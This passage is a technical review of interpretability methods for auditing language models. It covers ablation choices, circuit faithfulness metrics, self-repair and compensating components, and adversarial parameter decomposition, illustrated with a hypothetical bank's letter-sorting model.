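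This is probably because a transformer adds together the contributions of its layers. Suppose layers 5, 6 and 7 contribute 0, 3 and 1 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", for a total of 4. Tracing would point to layer 6, but someone who wants the model to answer "Rome" can add −10 at any of the three layers and get a total of −6. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a given fact, that only some of them happen to, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing measures where information travels in the intact model, which may not be where an edit would have the most effect.

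Ablation gives the researcher less freedom. In the same example, zeroing layer 5 would change nothing, while zeroing layer 6 would cut the total from 4 to 1. The effect depends on what the layer was contributing, although ablating a layer is not the same as removing it. COAR's scores also estimate the effect of the same operation that COAR-Edit performs, whereas Hase and colleagues used one kind of intervention to predict the success of another. Shah and colleagues cite their repairs as evidence that localisation can help with editing. That seems right for edits made by ablation, and it is compatible with the negative result for rewriting weights.

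### Successful edits as evidence of location

Developers may also argue in the other direction, that because changing certain heads changed the behaviour as intended, those heads must be responsible for it. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how weak this argument can be. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. An earlier method had identified 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where it represents truthfulness.

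Adding a fixed vector to the output of those 16 heads made the answers more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads had much less effect. This comparison seemed convincing only because the fixed vector was a poor edit. When Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, random heads often worked just as well as the chosen ones. They also tried 24 single heads picked at random, and at five of them an edit was about as effective as retraining the model's attention layers as a whole.

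The bank's auditor can learn more about the eight heads if the developer zeroed them than if the developer optimised new values for them, because success with optimised values may be due more to the optimisation than to the heads. Even with zeroing, the auditor would want to see what happens with other sets of eight.

Work from 2026 gives further evidence of the gap between locating a fact and editing it, and suggests that the location found also depends on wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring these methods, traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the phrasing. These are only a few examples, but rephrasing is about the mildest shift that a deployed model will meet. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared ordinary language models with models that fill in masked words in several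 passes. In both kinds, tracing and editing pointed to the same broad region, the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last word of the subject. But the best layers for editing weren't exactly the ones that tracing picked out, so Park and Jo chose them by measuring the edits directly.

### When the location does matter

A repair can correct a model's outputs without removing the cause of the problem. Researchers normally can't check for this because they don't know where a model stores a given piece of information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, and let the data about each group of people update only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied several methods for making a model forget, and checked whether these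 changed the weights that held the details.

Boglioni and colleagues measure the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. Chance gives 0.5. When the 1-billion-parameter model had to forget email addresses, the most effective practical method scored only 0.515, even though the model's outputs suggested that the method had worked well. The researchers also gave a simple method the right set and let it change only those weights. As expected, it scored 0.915, and it made the model forget slightly more than the practical method did.

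The difference became clearer when they trained the models further on other people's details and prompted them repeatedly. Email addresses that the models had apparently forgotten came back, and the fewest returned under the method with the true locations. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the best practical method held up equally well. Developers often continue to train deployed systems after an audit, so a model might pass every output test in the audit and recover the unwanted behaviour after a routine update. The experiment may overstate how much knowing the location helps in practice, since ordinary training doesn't confine information to a known 5% of the weights.

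A repair can damage a model's other knowledge even when researchers have located the target accurately. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports a comparison that varied only the model, keeping the data and forgetting methods the same. With all three methods, models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate could forget the target with less damage to the rest. The same repair may therefore do more damage in one model than in another, even if researchers have located the target equally well in both.

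## How the choice of ablation changes the finding

The developer of the letter sorter reports that ablating eight heads cut the name effect from 6 percentage points to 0.3. The auditor can't interpret this result without knowing what the developer substituted for the heads' output, because the size of the drop depends on the replacement as well as on the heads. This is a problem for the second premise, which takes the drop as a sign of what the heads do in the intact model.

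### What each replacement tests

| Ablation | What the component outputs instead | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | What does the model do if this component adds nothing? |
| Mean | Its average output over a dataset | How much does the model depend on the way this output varies across the dataset? |
| Resample | Its output on another input, drawn at random | What does the model do if this component responds to the wrong input? |
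| Optimal | The constant that keeps the model's output closest to normal | How well could the model do with this component stuck at one value? |

Zero ablation can disrupt later layers, because a head may add much the same vector to the residual stream on every input and those layers may depend on it. Mean ablation preserves that constant part and deletes only the variation, but the average can be a value the component never produces. For example, a neuron that outputs +1 after a double quotation mark and −1 after a single one averages 0 if the two are equally common. Resampling avoids this by using real outputs, though each comes from a different input.

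Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed optimal ablation because replacing a component's output deletes information about the input and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, if a head normally signals that "John" occurs twice, and a researcher replaces its output with the head's output on a sentence in which "Mary" occurs twice, later heads lose the right signal and receive a misleading one.

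All four replacements remove all the information the component carried about the input, so any difference between their effects must come from spoofing. Let g(a) be the average distance between the ablated and intact models' outputs when the component is fixed at a. Resampling uses many values of a, so its effect is the average of g(a) over those values, which can't be lower than the smallest g(a) among them. If resampling draws two values equally often, with g = 0.2 and g = 0.6, its effect is 0.4. The best constant has an effect of at most 0.2, so at least half of the resampling effect is spoofing.

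On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, most of the effect measured by the older methods seems to have come from spoofing. For the median head or MLP block, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. The choice of ablation also affected how well a small circuit appeared to explain the task. In Li and Janson's search for the best circuits with 1,000 connections, the remaining error was 62% lower with optimal constants than with means, and 88% lower than with resampling.

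Optimal ablation doesn't remove a component either. Li and Janson acknowledge that any constant may still convey information to later layers. They train the constant on the task's inputs, so it may suit other inputs less well.

### A component that always outputs 5

Suppose the letter sorter sends a letter to the hardship queue whenever its hardship score is positive, and one component adds 5 to the score of every English test letter. On one of these letters, the rest of the model contributes −3, so the score is 2 and the letter goes to that queue.

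Zero ablation lowers the total to −3 and the letter leaves the queue, so the component looks important. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average, which is also 5, so nothing changes. Resampling and optimal ablation give the same result as mean ablation, so an auditor who used any of these three would record the component as unimportant.

Now suppose the component outputs 1 on Polish letters. A Polish letter that is otherwise the same has a total of −2 and does not reach the hardship queue. The component alone accounts for the difference, so the verdict of "unimportant" no longer holds once Polish customers write in.

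The auditor made no mistake in the measurement. On the test letters the component's output didn't vary, so it couldn't explain any variation in the sorting. But mean and resample ablation take their replacement values from the test distribution, which therefore becomes part of the measurement. Testing Polish letters as well may not be enough to expose the problem, as the changes in the hardship score show:

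| Letters tested | Replaced with the English average (5) | Replaced with the Polish average (1) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | −4 |
| Polish | +4 | 0 |

An auditor who tested each language with its own average would conclude both times that the component doesn't matter, because the effect appears only when the letters and the average come from different languages.

Miller and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a tiny transformer whose mechanism was known because its weights were compiled from a program. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of the model's connections supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had concluded that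 three automated methods failed to recover the full circuit, but they had searched with resampling and compared the results with a circuit defined using zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, and ablated connections throughout, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

### One circuit, many scores

By 2024, researchers had published faithfulness scores for many circuits, and Miller and colleagues asked how much those scores depended on procedure. They listed six choices a researcher has to make, including the replacement value, the token positions to ablate, and whether to ablate nodes or the edges that connect them. No two of the seven well-known studies they compared had made the same six choices.

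The choice between ablating nodes and ablating edges affects what counts as the circuit. Keeping a node leaves all its outgoing connections active, including those that the circuit diagram leaves out. When Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to convert one circuit from nodes to edges in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, they needed 587 connections to reproduce what its nodes did, compared with the 30 in its diagram.

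The original test of the IOI circuit used mean ablation of nodes at particular token positions and gave a score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores were substantially higher. The median was well over 100% when they ablated edges at particular positions, which best matches the circuit as its discoverers described it. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, which is unrelated to the circuit. Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests whether a circuit includes the machinery for predicting that the next word should be a name, whereas mean ablation leaves that prediction in place and tests only the choice between names.

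More recent measurements show the same sensitivity. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the hand-made IOI circuit with three replacements and also checked how often the circuit reproduced the model's wrong answers.

| Replacement outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Model's errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 40.6% |
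| Optimal | 0.906 | 10.0% |

The circuit looks nearly complete under mean ablation and considerably less so under resampling, but it best reproduces the model's mistakes under resampling. On the Docstring task, the choice of ablation determined which of two circuits looked better. The hand-made circuit scored 1.017 under mean ablation and 0.765 under resampling, while a circuit found by an automated method scored 0.729 and 0.918. The two circuits differ in size, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

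### Better circuits with lower scores

Geng and colleagues removed that objection in October 2026 by comparing only circuits of equal size. They used three tasks on GPT-2 small, one task on a four-layer language model, and ten artificial models with known mechanisms. For each circuit they calculated two scores on separate sets of 100 prompts. Faithfulness (F) was the negative KL divergence between the intact model's outputs and the circuit's, so higher is better. Held-out behaviour (Q) was the share of prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, except on the Greater-Than task, where it was the share of valid end years.

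A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better behaviour has the lower faithfulness. If B is the better circuit and W the worse, then

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

For example, B might agree with the model on 95% of prompts and have a faithfulness score of −0.30, while W agrees on 90% and scores −0.25. A researcher who trusted the faithfulness score would choose W.

Geng and colleagues produced circuits without any search method by replacing components of a published circuit with others, from a single component up to 75% of them. They then compared the altered circuits with one another, keeping Q the same and changing only the ablation used to calculate F.

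| Task | Misranked under resampling | Under mean ablation | Under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, the score under zero ablation ranked pairs of circuits no better than random choice, which would misrank about half of them. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score did worse by 25.5 percentage points on average.

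Circuits from real search methods had the same problem. Geng and colleagues ran four automated methods on the four language-model tasks and compared pairs of circuits found by the same method. Resampling misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method. The average loss of held-out behaviour in the misranked pairs was only 0.9 to 2.0 points, or about one or two prompts in a hundred, so many were probably near-ties. Replacing KL divergence with the logit difference or a difference in probabilities barely changed the overall misranking rate.

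### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute much of the misranking to what they call context distortion. When a researcher replaces the signals from outside a circuit, its components receive different inputs and compute different outputs. A circuit can therefore score well because it tolerates the replacement values, even if it reproduces the intact model poorly.

They tested this explanation on 100 misranked pairs, selected because the error was at least half a point and appeared on both sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the two circuits and left the circuits themselves unchanged. They tried up to 50 combinations of connections per pair, and counted a success only if the same combination also corrected the ranking on prompts not used in the search. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of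 the groups of connections was enough.

Resampling succeeded just as often, in 49 of 50 pairs. A value that is normal for the sentence it came from can still disrupt a component processing another sentence. However, with 50 attempts per pair, some reversals may have been easy to find, and an auditor would also want to know how often the same treatment makes a correct ranking wrong. Geng and colleagues warn that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't have computed.

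Their measure, Q, has a further weakness because it also relies on resampling. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling disagree about which circuit is better, but not that resampling is right. If they had measured Q under zero ablation, resampling might have had the high error rate. Q does have some independent support, since the known circuits of the artificial models scored between 97% and 100%, and circuits generally scored lower as more of their components were swapped. But the published Docstring circuit scored only 34%, which could mean that the circuit is poor or that resampling disrupts it. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can also match the model's answers by a different mechanism. The test prompts also came from the same narrow tasks as the other prompts.

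### Realistic replacements and stable findings

Checking that altered activations look normal may not screen out misleading interventions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, researchers planted dormant pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to create cases where they knew which interventions produced the expected answer through a planted pathway. Two common measures of distance from normal activations were poor at identifying those interventions. On a task about gendered pronouns, the measures did worse than chance because the misleading interventions tended to be closer to normal than the genuine ones.

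Such cases seem to be rare in some unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when the researchers barred the search from using the genuine signal. These experiments changed an answer by patching activations, so they are less informative about zero and mean ablation. The check would also miss a pathway in which each neuron stayed within its normal range but their combination was unusual.

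Some findings hold when the replacement changes. Li and Subramani studied overlapping circuits using zero ablation, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranked highest for recalling facts under both zero and mean ablation, although the effect sizes differed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested ways to identify heads that compensate when others are ablated. Ablating one head at a time gave an accuracy score between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A ranking that accounted for the other ablated heads scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under all four replacements tried.

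A ranking may therefore be more stable than the size of an effect, at least in these small models. This only partly helps the bank, because its developer relies on a size, the 0.3 points that remained after the ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) includes a check that would help, which is to test the same fixed sets of heads under removal and under patching in two directions, and report how much the effect changes.

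### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI give the most explicit defence of mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero, which makes the circuits much smaller and easier to read. To test a circuit, they fixed each activation outside it at that activation's mean over the training data.

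Gao and colleagues compare mean ablation with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022. An explanation passes causal scrubbing only if performance stays the same in two tests. The first swaps values of a component that are equivalent according to the explanation. The second replaces the output of a supposedly irrelevant component with any value it takes on the training data, whereas mean ablation tries only the average. Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, and that in early results the second test was much harder to pass than mean ablation. They also write that full confidence in a circuit will require some version of causal scrubbing.

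They defend averaging against three objections. The first is that averages can put a model into an abnormal state. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant components, and that an abnormal state should usually hurt performance. The second is that the effects on the score are unpredictable. They reply that the score will probably be too low on average and is unlikely to be too high. The third is that averaging may delete variation that the model needs. As evidence against this, they also ablated the circuit itself and found that performance collapsed.

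The first two replies are reasonable if the question is whether one circuit is good enough, because the errors would mostly count against it. They are less convincing when a researcher has to choose between circuits, because Geng and colleagues later found that replacement values can damage a better circuit more than a worse one. On IOI, mean ablation misranked about a quarter of the circuit pairs.

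Gao and colleagues also argue that mean ablation finds parts of a circuit that activation patching misses. In one of their tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching from one to the other leaves the name unchanged and misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Activation patching misses the component that always outputs 5 for the same reason.

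Averaging over all the training data, as they did, makes that mistake less likely. Suppose the bank's component averages 2 over a broad collection of letters in several languages. Replacing its output on the English letter with 2 lowers the hardship score from 2 to −1, and the letter leaves the queue, so the auditor learns that the component matters. Causal scrubbing would also involve trying the value 1. Neither test would show that the component matters if the collection contained no Polish letters and the component output 5 on every letter in it.

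## Components that compensate for one another

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, the effect of ablating a component depends on the other components. If an auditor ablates a head in the letter sorter and the output doesn't change, the head may be idle, or other heads may have made up for its loss. This is a further problem for the second premise, that the effect of an ablation shows what the ablated components do in the intact model.

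### Redundant pairs and cancelling pairs

Suppose two heads, A and B, each output 1 when a letter mentions rent arrears, and a later layer passes on the larger of the two values. Zeroing one head doesn't change the output, because the other still supplies a 1, but zeroing both drops it to 0. Ablating one head at a time would therefore fail to show that the output depends on these heads.

Now suppose A adds 2 to the hardship score and B subtracts 2. Zeroing either head moves the score by 2 points, but zeroing both leaves it unchanged. An auditor who only zeroed both at once would conclude that the sorter used neither.

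| Heads zeroed | Output when a later layer takes the larger of 1 and 1 | Output when the heads add +2 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | +2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

The interaction between two components is the drop in output from ablating both, minus the sum of the drops from ablating each one alone. For the redundant pair, the interaction is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. For the cancelling pair, the separate drops are 2 and −2, so the interaction is 0 − (2 − 2) = 0. A formula that sums component scores, such as COAR's, can therefore describe the cancelling pair exactly but not the redundant one.

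Heimersheim and Nanda point out that redundancy is easier to find by working in the opposite direction. The auditor starts from a letter that doesn't mention arrears, on which both heads output 0, and restores one head's output to its value on the original letter. Restoring either head raises the output to 1, so the auditor finds both. The method fails when the output needs both heads, because restoring only one is not enough.

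The two directions can disagree widely in a real model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared them on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, pairing each ordinary prompt with one that mentioned three different names. Overriding one of the name-copying heads on the ordinary prompt lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth among the 144 heads. Restoring the same head on the altered prompt raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head did. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two directions was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

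When the altered prompt only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92. Interactions shrink when the two inputs are similar. This is reassuring for the bank when patching between the developer's paired letters, which differ only in the customer's name, but not when zeroing the heads, which can change their outputs much more.

### Self-repair

In self-repair, other components change their output after an ablation and so reduce its measured effect. Wang and colleagues found an early case in the IOI circuit, where backup heads did more of the copying after the usual name-copying heads were ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating the three main name-copying heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times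 as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it the openings of 1,209 factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred next token. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated, including any response from later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

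This was partly because some later attention layers contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less once an attention layer that had raised it was missing. At the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated in this way even though its developers had trained it without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training and which Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause.

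Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of one type of prompt. They calculate

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In models of several families and sizes, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

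Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from another head or neuron. Before computing the logits, a language model rescales the residual stream to a standard size, a step called LayerNorm in many models. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which a head contributes 0.5. Ablating the head makes the stream slightly smaller, so the rescaling might enlarge what remains by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they caution against treating the figure as precise. An auditor can prevent this by keeping the scaling factor at its original value during the ablation.

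They also traced some repair to neurons that partly offset the output of earlier components. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3. This differs from the cancelling pair above, where B subtracted 2 regardless of A's output.

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was less of a problem for finding circuits than it might seem. A researcher only needs to know whether a component matters, and partial repair usually leaves some effect to detect. This gives the bank little reassurance, because its developer relies on the exact size of a small effect.

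### Opposition already present in the intact model

Rushing and Nanda doubted that the repair had a single explanation because it varied so much. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. They say the components that seem to step in after an ablation were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model, and the ablation merely releases that opposition.

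They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. They then set the core to a series of values and measured how other units responded. To compare these values across statements, they converted each one into a dose:

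λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where v is the value they gave the neuron, m is the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner statement minus its value on the original.

Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false partner. Then m = 4, and for the true statement Δ = −4. The usual ablations of this neuron could give very different doses:

| Intervention on the true statement | Neuron's value | Dose | Signal that the statement is true |
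|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 | Intact |
| Resample from another true statement with value 6 | 6 | +1 | Intact |
| Mean ablation, if the dataset average is 5 | 5 | +0.5 | Halved |
| Set to the midpoint | 4 | 0 | Removed |
| Resample from a false statement with value 2 | 2 | −1 | Inverted |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | Inverted and doubled |

An auditor who finds no effect at a dose near +1 learns nothing about the neuron, because the replacement carries the same signal as the original. At a dose of −2, the neuron signals "false" more strongly than it would on the false statement. Only a dose of 0 removes the signal, and none of the three standard ablations reliably gives that dose.

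Between −1 and +1, the contribution of a later unit r to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

contribution of r = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, averaged over true and false statements, and γ is the strength of the link to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. Take a counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −2. In the intact model it contributes −1.5, so it works against the correct answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes +0.5, and at −1 it contributes +2.5. Someone who saw only the result of the ablation might think that a helper had switched on, although the unit followed the same rule throughout.

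Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1. These lines also predicted the responses at +0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model, though they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out other smooth curves. They chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common among other units. The main experiments cover one true-or-false task, measured at a single token.

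They found the same pattern in seven of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small that their method could test, and all seven were counterweights. Other measurements of that circuit are more mixed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found one backup head that lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raised it by 0.24 once the name-copying heads were removed, which fits the idea of released opposition. Another backup head raised it by only 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the removal. Three more had about the same effect in both conditions, so they weren't compensating in this test.

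A nearly idle head that becomes useful when other heads are removed looks like a classic backup, but it could also be a counterweight whose opposition happens to offset its other contributions. A researcher has to test intermediate levels of ablation to tell which it is. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the backups responded more as more of the name-copying heads were ablated. This suggests a gradual response, although three heads allow only a few levels to be tested.

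### What "no effect" can mean

Suppose that ablating head A leaves the hardship score unchanged. The auditor can learn more by repeating the ablation while holding a later head, B, at its normal output:

| Explanation | Intact model | After ablating A | After ablating A with B held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has no influence | A adds 0 | No change | No change |
| B is a backup | A adds 3, B adds 0 | A adds 0, B adds 3 | Score falls from 3 to 0 |
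| B is a counterweight | A adds 3, B subtracts 3 | Both add 0 | Score falls from 0 to −3 |
| The replacement carried A's usual signal | A adds 3 | A still adds 3 | No change |

Holding B fixed reveals compensation in both of the middle cases, and B's contribution in the intact model shows which case applies. If B is a backup, the claim that ablating A removes the effect is false. If B is a counterweight, A and B have no net effect on the letters tested, but they could have one on other letters, for instance if B responded less strongly to A's output on a Polish letter.

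The auditor can rule out the last row by comparing the replacement with the head's normal output. If the two are close, the test was too weak.

### Searching for the components that compensate

An auditor usually won't know which head to hold fixed. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from a known set of heads and ablates every other head twice, once with the known set in place and once with it missing. It then ranks them by how much their effect grows when the known set is missing. For the bank's eight heads and the 136 others, this takes 274 runs per letter, far fewer than searching every group of heads would take.

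To check that the method wasn't simply responding to damage, the researchers repeated the test with other sets of three heads whose ablation disrupted GPT-2 small about as much as ablating the name-copying heads. With those sets, the method identified the backups no better than chance. They also tested whether the heads it selected did the repairing. With the name-copying heads ablated, holding the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs reduced the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

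The method tests the other heads one at a time, so it would also miss two heads that could each stand in for the bank's eight. Each would mask the other's effect, as in the redundant pair.

Ablating more heads doesn't necessarily expose more of the mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit had helped while the circuit was intact, but pushed the model towards the wrong name after it was ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only an exhaustive search over combinations is guaranteed to account for such interactions, and that this isn't feasible for current models.

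### Splitting weights into removable pieces

Parameter decomposition trains a new set of components, made from pieces of the weights, so that the ones a given input doesn't need can be removed safely. This differs from accepting heads as the components and then discovering that they interact. The line of work began with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and continued with *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD, 2025), which defines a piece as unimportant on an input to the extent that ablating it leaves the output unchanged. Removing any or all of the fully unimportant pieces, in whole or in part, should leave the output the same.

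Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a stricter version called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Four of the eight researchers work at Goodfire, the company that will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A rank-one piece is a matrix that measures how strongly one pattern (v) is present in its input and adds a proportional amount of one fixed vector (u) to the output. A piece can span several attention heads, so this method doesn't require assuming that heads are the right units.

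A second neural network, the causal importance function, receives the model's internal activations and predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece at every token position. During training, the researchers multiply each piece by

g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays intact. One with g = 0 can end up at any strength from nothing to full, and one with g = 0.4 never falls below 40%. The training adjusts the pieces and the importance function together to keep five quantities small:

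- The change in the model's output when r is random for every piece. The researchers measure this change by KL divergence.
- The change in output when an optimiser has searched for the most damaging values of r. This is adversarial ablation. The search varies what to remove from the model and leaves the input text alone.
- The total predicted importance, so that each input needs as few pieces as possible.
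- An extra charge for pieces that are important often. A piece that matters half the time costs more than two pieces that each matter a quarter of the time, which encourages the training to separate unrelated jobs.
- The difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces.

The requirement that any combination of unimportant components be removable handles the cancelling pair. Removing +2 and −2 together is harmless but removing either one alone is not, so the importance function has to mark both as important. For the redundant pair, the requirement allows more than one answer. Marking A as important and B as unimportant satisfies it, since the output stays at 1 whatever happens to B, and so does the opposite choice. A list of important components can therefore leave out a working backup.

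Bushnaq and colleagues justify the demand with a deliberately bad decomposition. It has a separate piece for every training text, built to give the right output on that text, and marks all the other pieces as unimportant there. Keeping only the important piece would reproduce the model's output perfectly on every training text, but the pieces would be a lookup table and would explain nothing about a new text. Requiring that the output stay the same whichever unimportant pieces are kept rules this out, because keeping some of them would spoil the output. The requirement also means that explanations of two inputs can be combined, since the pieces that matter for one should not change the output on the other. Both properties are relevant to an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about untested inputs.

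### How robust the pieces are

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method produced 9,972 pieces in use, of which an average of 205, or about 2%, mattered at any one token position. When they ablated the unimportant pieces by random amounts, the model's average prediction error on held-out text rose from 2.71 to 2.84, about the level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. Keeping only the pieces with any predicted importance gave an error of 2.94, equivalent to 12% of the training.

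Deliberately harmful ablations had a much larger effect:

| Steps in the search for a harmful ablation | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If there were only two possible tokens, a divergence of 0.83 would correspond to the probability of the favoured one falling from 0.9 to about 0.29. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8, and at 160 steps the ablated model was far worse than that. The search could ablate pieces only to the extent that the importance function had rated them unimportant, so some combinations of supposedly removable pieces matter a great deal.

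However, complete robustness may be the wrong goal. Suppose 1,000 idle pieces each contribute a little noise, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, so that they sum to zero. An optimiser that removed every negative one would leave a total of +5, which could easily change the answer even though the model wasn't using any of them. To limit this effect, Bushnaq and colleagues made the search in the table use the same ablation for a whole batch of texts. A damaging ablation then has to exploit a weakness that many texts share.

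They admit that they don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest, as a practical standard, that a decomposition should withstand the ablations someone might realistically perform, on the inputs that person cares about. They add that a failure may do limited harm if it affects only a few inputs. That standard is reasonable for research, but an auditor may have to be stricter, since those few inputs could be the letters of customers whom the bank treats unfairly.

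Bushnaq and colleagues still think substantially more robustness is achievable, and they want better search methods and more accurate importance functions. They describe their 67-million-parameter model as small. They suggest decomposing a model on only part of its data to save computing time, but this would recover only the pieces relevant to that part. If the bank's developer decomposed the sorter using only English letters, the result could leave out pieces that the sorter uses only for Polish.

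### Predicted importance on unfamiliar inputs

The importance function is itself a trained network. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it describes. They trained it on a subset of the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, so it could make mistakes on text unlike the Pile, just as the original model could. This is an inference from how they trained it. The robustness figures above don't test it, because they measure robustness to unusual ablations, not to unusual inputs.

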